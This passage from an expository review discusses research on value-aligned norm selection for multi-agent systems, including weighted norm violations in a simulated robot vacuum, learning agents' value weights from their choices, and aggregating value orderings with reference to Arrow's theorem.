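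When a car is coming, the driver does need to compare the two values. A driver who won't risk a collision for the sake of progress stops. A more reckless driver changes lane and relies on the other driver to stop. This works only if the other driver is less reckless, so whether to break the rule also depends on the other driver's value ordering.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) defines conflict in a way that separates these two cases. A conflict arises when agents, given their beliefs, can't identify a strategy that serves their goals better than every alternative. An agent can then resolve the conflict itself, make someone else responsible for resolving it, or hand over control, for example to a human driver. Handing over control is reasonable for an agent whose values are only partly ranked, if there is enough time.

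Letting agents break norms for the sake of their values is risky if they have bad values, so Bench-Capon and Modgil consider which orderings of values are acceptable. They think morality may determine only a partial order, which allows several different orderings but rules out others. In one of their examples, based on Aesop's fable, an ant agrees to pay a grasshopper for singing. If the harvest fails and the ant has no food to spare, it can justify either keeping the agreement or saving its own life. If there is plenty of food, no acceptable ordering justifies refusing to pay.

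Bench-Capon and Modgil judge an agent's choices by whether they will be acceptable to the society it acts in. They suggest looking for that society's ordering of values in court decisions, which often show which value a judge preferred, and in fables and parables, which people tell to teach such preferences. The ordering can change as courts respond to changing values. They don't propose learning it by data mining, because that finds common rules, whereas the cases that matter here are exceptions, which a single court decision can establish.

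This evidence may still fit several orderings. In the traffic example, one acceptable ordering might require the driver to stop, while another might require a lane change. The standard therefore limits what agents may do but does not always determine a single action. It also depends on the society's existing judgements, so it offers little protection if those judgements are bad.

### Putting a price on violations

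Bench-Capon and Modgil's driver has to guess what the other driver will do. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) deal with uncertainty through probabilities and a numerical weight for each norm. They suggest using priorities first, then weights for norms that have equal priority or can't be compared, but in their experiments the weights decide every conflict.

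They tested the method on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

At each time step, the robot can suspend any of its norms at a cost equal to their weights. Costs count for slightly less the later they occur, so if Wₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t, the cost of a course of action is

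W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …, with γ = 0.99.

The robot looks for the course of action with the lowest expected cost. In one test, it finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while vacuuming up the water costs at least 200, so the robot waits.

In another test, the robot finds broken glass in one room while the person is in the other. The person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which has a penalty of 200, so the robot cleans up the glass.

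In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 0.8 × 5 × 0.99 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

This result depends on the weights and on the discount factor γ, which sets how much future violations count. If γ were 0.995 and the weights stayed the same, the penalty would be 200 for leaving the glass forever and 3.98 for the interruption, so vacuuming would be the better choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

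Under a lexicographic rule with the same ranking of norms, the robot would choose the warning whatever the discount factor, because avoiding damage would come before both cleaning and politeness. But if the robot couldn't warn anyone, it would have to accept any amount of damage to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. With weights, a 0.5% chance of injury counts as much as one step of damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave lexicographic orderings to future work.

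Their method requires someone to decide that an injury is 200 times as bad as a step of damage to the robot. The weights attach directly to norms, with no values to justify them, so the robot can only report which norm had the greater expected cost. Bench-Capon and Modgil's agents can explain a violation by naming the value it protects.

The calculation also slows as the number of norms grows. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so 20 norms give more than a million combinations at each step, whereas the solvers used for norm selection can often handle thousands of norms. An authority could combine the two approaches, using selection to remove conflicts that hold in all circumstances and leaving its agents to resolve only the occasional ones.

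## Forming one value ordering from many agents

The methods for selecting norms take society's ordering of values as given, and Serramia Amoros calls obtaining it an open question. The usual approach is to find out how each agent orders the values, then combine those orderings into one. If an authority thinks some values can't be ranked against each other, both steps need to leave them unranked, but either step can introduce a ranking.

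### Learning an agent's values from its choices

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* that thinking about values takes a lot of effort, and that people find it easier to choose between concrete alternatives. Several methods therefore infer people's values from their choices, rather than having an authority ask people to rank their values directly.

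Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, divide the task in two. Their program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, as a function A that gives every option a number for how well it serves the value. It then learns how much weight an agent gives to each value. The agent's score for an option e is

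w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e),

and the agent prefers the option with the higher score. They use "value system" for the resulting ranking of options, whereas the norm-selection papers use it for an ordering of the values themselves.

In their example, a driver can take a quick route through the city centre or a slower motorway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, the value with the greater weight. A lexicographic rule would compare efficiency first and choose the city route.

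The weights don't directly give an ordering of the values either, because they depend on the units. If the program measured efficiency in units a quarter of the size, the city route would score −7.2 for efficiency and the weight would fall from 2 to 0.5. The driver would make the same choices, but efficiency would have less weight than sustainability. An authority can use the weights to order the values only if it first puts the values on comparable scales.

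To learn what a value means, the program compares pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each pair, it receives a number showing how much better the first trajectory, τ, serves the value than the second, τ′:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)).

A y of 0.5 means they serve it equally well, and a y close to 1 means the first serves it much better. A neural network learns to reproduce these numbers. The program learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would make an agent's observed behaviour the best choice.

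The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, regardless of the consequences). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten runs.

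| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Firefighters | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| Drivers | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| Drivers | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The program recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It did worse with the drivers because fast roads also save fuel, so different weights for sustainability and efficiency can explain the same routes. In the last row, the agent gives all three values equal weight, but the learned weights put comfort first. If an authority selected norms by turning those weights into a strict order and applying a lexicographic rule, it would give comfort absolute priority because of a difference of 0.016.

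Learning the weights was also easier in these tests than it would be with real people. The simulated agents actually used fixed weights, and the program learned them from each agent's exact decision rule instead of a limited sample of its behaviour.

### How learning removes gaps

An agent who can't rank two options still has to take one of them. Suppose a driver thinks efficiency matters between two and four times as much as sustainability, but has no exact figure in mind. The city route scores higher than the motorway only if efficiency matters more than 2.67 times as much, so the driver can't rank the two routes and could reasonably take either. The program infers a ratio below 2.67 if the driver takes the motorway and above 2.67 if the driver takes the city route, so in both cases it records a preference the driver doesn't have.

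The model couldn't represent the gap even if the driver reported it, because it gives each option a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The weights are also numbers, so the model can't represent two values as incomparable. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that people's preferences may be incomplete because some values are incommensurable, but their model also ranks every pair of options.

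In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) let agents answer that they prefer one of two trajectories or are indifferent. An agent that finds the two incomparable has no suitable answer, since "indifferent" would record a tie.

A program could avoid some false precision by keeping every set of weights that fits an agent's choices, and ranking one option above another only when it scores higher under all of them. But the gaps in that ordering would reflect missing information about the agent rather than options the agent has left unranked.

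Lera-Leri and colleagues get individual rankings differently, but their method also removes gaps. In 2020, residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. For each person, a value's score is the total points they gave to the policies for which that value is relevant. If leadership and cooperation both score 80, but the person's explanations mention only cooperation, cooperation ranks higher, even though the person may never have compared the two.

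### One set of weights or several

The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses real choices by 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. With one set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the average person's choices. With three groups, each with its own weights, it matched 84.5%.

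| Group's main value | Weight of that value | People in the group | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Saving time | 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Saving money | 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

The improvement alone doesn't show that there are three kinds of traveller, because allowing a model more groups never makes its best possible fit worse. Trip purposes are better evidence, since the program didn't use them to form the groups. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time but only 9% of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cared most about money but 8% of all travellers.

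When the program had to use one set of weights for everybody, it gave comfort almost all the weight, though Swiss travellers probably care about other things too. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so comfort was only partly ordered, and the researchers let the program fill in the missing comparisons. They suggest that it may have filled them in to fit people's choices. The weight on comfort may therefore include preferences that were really about time or money.

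The paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extends the method to agents that make a series of decisions, and tests it only on simulated societies. One society has 28 drivers with 14 different sets of weights for achievement, safety and comfort. The extended method sorted the drivers into four to six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences it hadn't seen during training, while an existing method used five to nine groups and matched 89.0%. In a society of 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, the extended method matched 96.8% and the existing one 92.2%.

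A few groups can therefore represent many different agents fairly well. But the method treats any remaining disagreement within a group as error, even if the agents really have different values.

### Unanimous preferences and majority votes

Suppose the authority has learned how three agents, Ana, Ben and Cleo, rank three values. The table lists each agent's values from most to least important and shows what happens if Ben reverses his ranking.

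| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | All three agree | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ben's change | v2, v1, v3 | v1, v2, v3 | v1, v3, v2 | v1 above v3 | v1, v2, v3 |
| After Ben's change | v2, v1, v3 | v3, v2, v1 | v1, v3, v2 | Nothing | A cycle |

Before the change, all three people put v1 above v3, but they disagree about where to put v2. Keeping only their unanimous preferences gives the partial order from the three-value example, with v1 above v3 and v2 incomparable to both. Each person's ranking is complete, so the gaps in the partial order come entirely from disagreement. The three rankings are exactly the three completions of the partial order.

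Majority voting fills the gaps. Two of the three put v1 above v2, and two put v2 above v3, so the majority's ranking is v1, v2, v3. After Ben's change, however, majorities put v1 above v3, v3 above v2, and v2 above v1. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no value comes first and the ranking method can't use them.

One defence of majority voting assumes that people disagree because some of them are mistaken. If there is a correct answer and three people each have an independent 60% chance of finding it, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This argument makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether baggage scans prevent attacks. It is less convincing for whether safety matters more than free movement, because people may disagree about that without anyone being mistaken.

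Keeping only unanimous preferences leaves two values unranked whenever agents disagree about them. The result can never contain a cycle, because if everyone puts v1 above v2 and v2 above v3, everyone also puts v1 above v3. But even one dissenter is enough to prevent a ranking. If each of 795 people independently had a 99% chance of ranking one value above another, all of them would do so only about once in 3,000 times.

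A possible compromise is a high threshold, where society ranks one value above another only when more than (k − 1)/k of the agents do, with k being the number of values. If the agents' rankings are strict, this cannot produce a cycle. Every agent must disagree with at least one step of any cycle, but a cycle has at most k steps and fewer than 1/k of the agents disagree with each, so some agent would disagree with none. The authority can then add whatever follows by transitivity and get a partial order. However, each ranking needs the agreement of more than two-thirds of the agents when there are three values, and more than 90% when there are ten.

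Agents may also leave some pairs of values unranked. The authority might want to rank v1 above v2 if at least one agent does and nobody disagrees, so that agents without a view don't block those who have one. This rule can fail too. Suppose Ana only ranks v1 above v2, Ben only ranks v2 above v3, and Cleo only ranks v3 above v1. Nobody disagrees about any pair, but together the three judgements form a cycle.

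If the authority ranks one value above another only when everyone agrees, two values may be left unranked either because people disagree or because some have no view. The authority should record which reason applies, because more information may help someone who is undecided but won't necessarily settle a disagreement.

### Arrow's theorem when gaps are allowed

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems like the cycle go beyond majority voting. Suppose at least two agents rank at least three options, and a rule has to turn every possible combination of their rankings into a ranking for society. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

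- **Unanimity.** If every agent puts x above y, society does too.
- **Independence.** How society ranks x and y depends only on how the agents rank x and y.
- **No dictator.** No agent's strict preferences always become society's preferences.

If society's ordering may have gaps, keeping only unanimous preferences meets all three conditions. But it gives every agent a veto. If Ana puts v2 above v1, society can't put v1 above v2, whatever the others prefer. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2005) extends Arrow's theorem to partial orders and calls an agent with this kind of veto a weak dictator. It proves that with at least two agents and three options, any rule that meets the unanimity and independence conditions has at least one weak dictator.

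Their theorem lets the agents have any partial orders, but in society's ordering either all the options with nothing above them must be tied, or all the options with nothing below them must be. The ordering with v1 above v3 and v2 unranked meets neither condition, because v1 and v2 have nothing above them but aren't tied, and v2 and v3 have nothing below them but aren't tied. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the rule of keeping only unanimous preferences, although every agent still has a veto under that rule.

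A rule can avoid both dictators and vetoes by giving up independence. One such rule orders values by their average position in the agents' rankings. Suppose Ana ranks the values v1, v2, v3 and Ben ranks them v2, v1, v3. Then v1 and v2 tie with an average position of 1.5. If Ana moves v3 up to second place, v2's average becomes 2 and v1 ranks above it, although neither agent has changed their mind about v1 and v2.

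### Compromise between the majority and the worst-off

Averaging is one case of the method by Lera-Leri and colleagues. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed an earlier version in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, with Serramia among the authors. The method treats disagreement as a matter for compromise and looks for the positions that are closest to everyone's rankings. If Rᵢ(v) is value v's position in agent i's ranking, wᵢ is the agent's influence and S(v) is the position for society, the method minimises

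(the sum of wᵢ |Rᵢ(v) − S(v)|ᵖ over all agents i and values v)^(1/p).

The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose five people with equal influence put a value in positions 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5. With p = 1, society's position is the median, 1, which matches the majority's choice. With p = 2, it is the average, 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters and the position becomes 3, halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, because p = ∞ puts the consensus as close as possible to the person furthest from it.

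The table shows how the method ranked the five values for the 795 Dutch participants in the energy consultation. Lower numbers mean more important values.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
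| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties. Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place when p = 1, cost-effectiveness comes first for every p they tested from 2 to 10, and all five values tie when p = ∞. One would expect this last tie if, for each value, at least one person ranked it first and at least one ranked it last, because the midpoint would then be 3 regardless of the other rankings.

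Lera-Leri and colleagues call these rankings partial, but they contain ties rather than pairs of values left unranked. The difference affects which norms are chosen for Ana, Ben and Cleo after Ben reverses his ranking. Each value then has an average position of 2, so averaging turns the cycle into a three-way tie, and the ranking method would choose {a, c} over {b} only because {a, c} has more norms.

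The choice of p can also reverse a ranking. When 34 countries from the European Values Study are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks above religion if p is 1 or 2, but below it if p is 3 or more. At p = ∞, the preference for religion is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. A lexicographic rule would then give absolute priority to whichever value ranks first under the chosen p.

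For the European data, the researchers combined pairwise comparisons instead of positions. This version allows an agent to leave some pairs out. But it calculates a number for each pair separately, and with p = 1 and equal influence, that number follows the majority. If it were used for Ana, Ben and Cleo after Ben's change, the cycle would return. A cycle couldn't occur in the European case because there were only two values.

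### When people mean different things by a value

Lera-Leri and colleagues also combine people's views about which policies serve which values. Both extremes of p lose almost all of this information, so an authority couldn't use either result to choose norms that serve particular values. The most common link in the Dutch data was between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take the lead, but only 45.2% of participants made it. Since no link had a majority, with p = 1 no value is relevant to any policy. With p = ∞, every value has the same relevance, 0.5, to every policy.

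Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, give an example in which two people both rank security first but interpret it in opposite ways, one wanting widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A combined value system would still put security first, but its view of guns might match neither person's. Abia, Serramia and Alonso also object that Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't study the formal properties of their method, so it is hard to tell which uses it suits.

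Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a value out of the consensus if people's interpretations of it differ too much. In the three-value example, if the authority drops v2, norm b no longer promotes anything and {a, c} wins by default, whereas {b} remains an option if the authority keeps v2 but leaves it unranked. They also suggest splitting a value that people interpret differently, for example into public security and private security. People can then agree on what each value means, although they may disagree even more about which matters most.

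### Agreeing on norms instead of values

People can agree on norms without agreeing on values. Suppose Ben's ranking is v1, v2, v3 and Cleo's is v3, v2, v1. They disagree about every pair, so they have no unanimous value preferences. But the lexicographic procedure ranks {b} above {a, c} only if v2 comes first, and neither of them puts it first, so both prefer {a, c}. If the authority combined their values first and then checked every completion of the result, it would keep {b} on the list even though neither person prefers it.

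Combining values first can also overrule a majority. If Ana joins with the ranking v2, v1, v3, majorities put v2 above v1 and both above v3, so society's ranking matches Ana's and the method selects {b}. Ben and Cleo would still both choose {a, c}. Averaging the positions produces the same ranking and result.

To avoid this, the authority could apply the selection method to each person's ranking and then compare the norm systems they would choose. Abia and colleagues propose a similar principle, minimal decision divergence, which says that the combined value system should lead to decisions as close as possible to those the individual value systems would produce. They think this would suit participatory budgets, where citizens help decide how to spend public money. The principle does not yet have a finished method, and it would work best when there are few possible decisions to compare.

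Voting on norm systems can still produce cycles. If a, b and c all exclude one another, the choice is between {a}, {b} and {c}, and people rank these just as they rank the three values, so the three rankings that produced a cycle among the values would produce the same cycle among the norm systems.

### Several agreements instead of one

Combining everyone's values into one ordering may satisfy nobody. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) instead let agents form groups, each with its own agreement. Each agent states its weights for the values, its ratings of how well each option serves them, and how far it is willing to move from both. The program can start by linking agents whose positions are close enough for both to accept. Linked agents then repeatedly adjust towards one another, and a link lasts only while the agreement stays within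 both agents' limits.

Agents are less willing to compromise on the values they care about most. If an agent gives a value the weight w, and the group's rating of an option on that value differs from the agent's own by d, the agent's penalty is (d / (1 − w))². In one example, two friends both rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3. If the group's rating differs from theirs by one point, the penalty is 6.25 for the first friend and about 2.04 for the second.

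Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from the Dutch consultation and the European Values Study, and report that agents were substantially better off than under existing methods. But an agent's score measures how close the agreement is to that agent's own values, so a method that allows several agreements has a large advantage over any that allows only one. This method doesn't preserve gaps in the ranking either, because every agent and every group has numerical weights.

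The approach accepts compromise within each agent's limits and leaves larger disagreements in place. This works well if each group can live under its own norms, but a border needs one set of rules for everybody, so the authority would still have to choose between the groups. It could treat each group's ordering as one of the completions to check, and list the norm systems that are best for at least one group. With three groups, it would check only three orderings, however many values there were.
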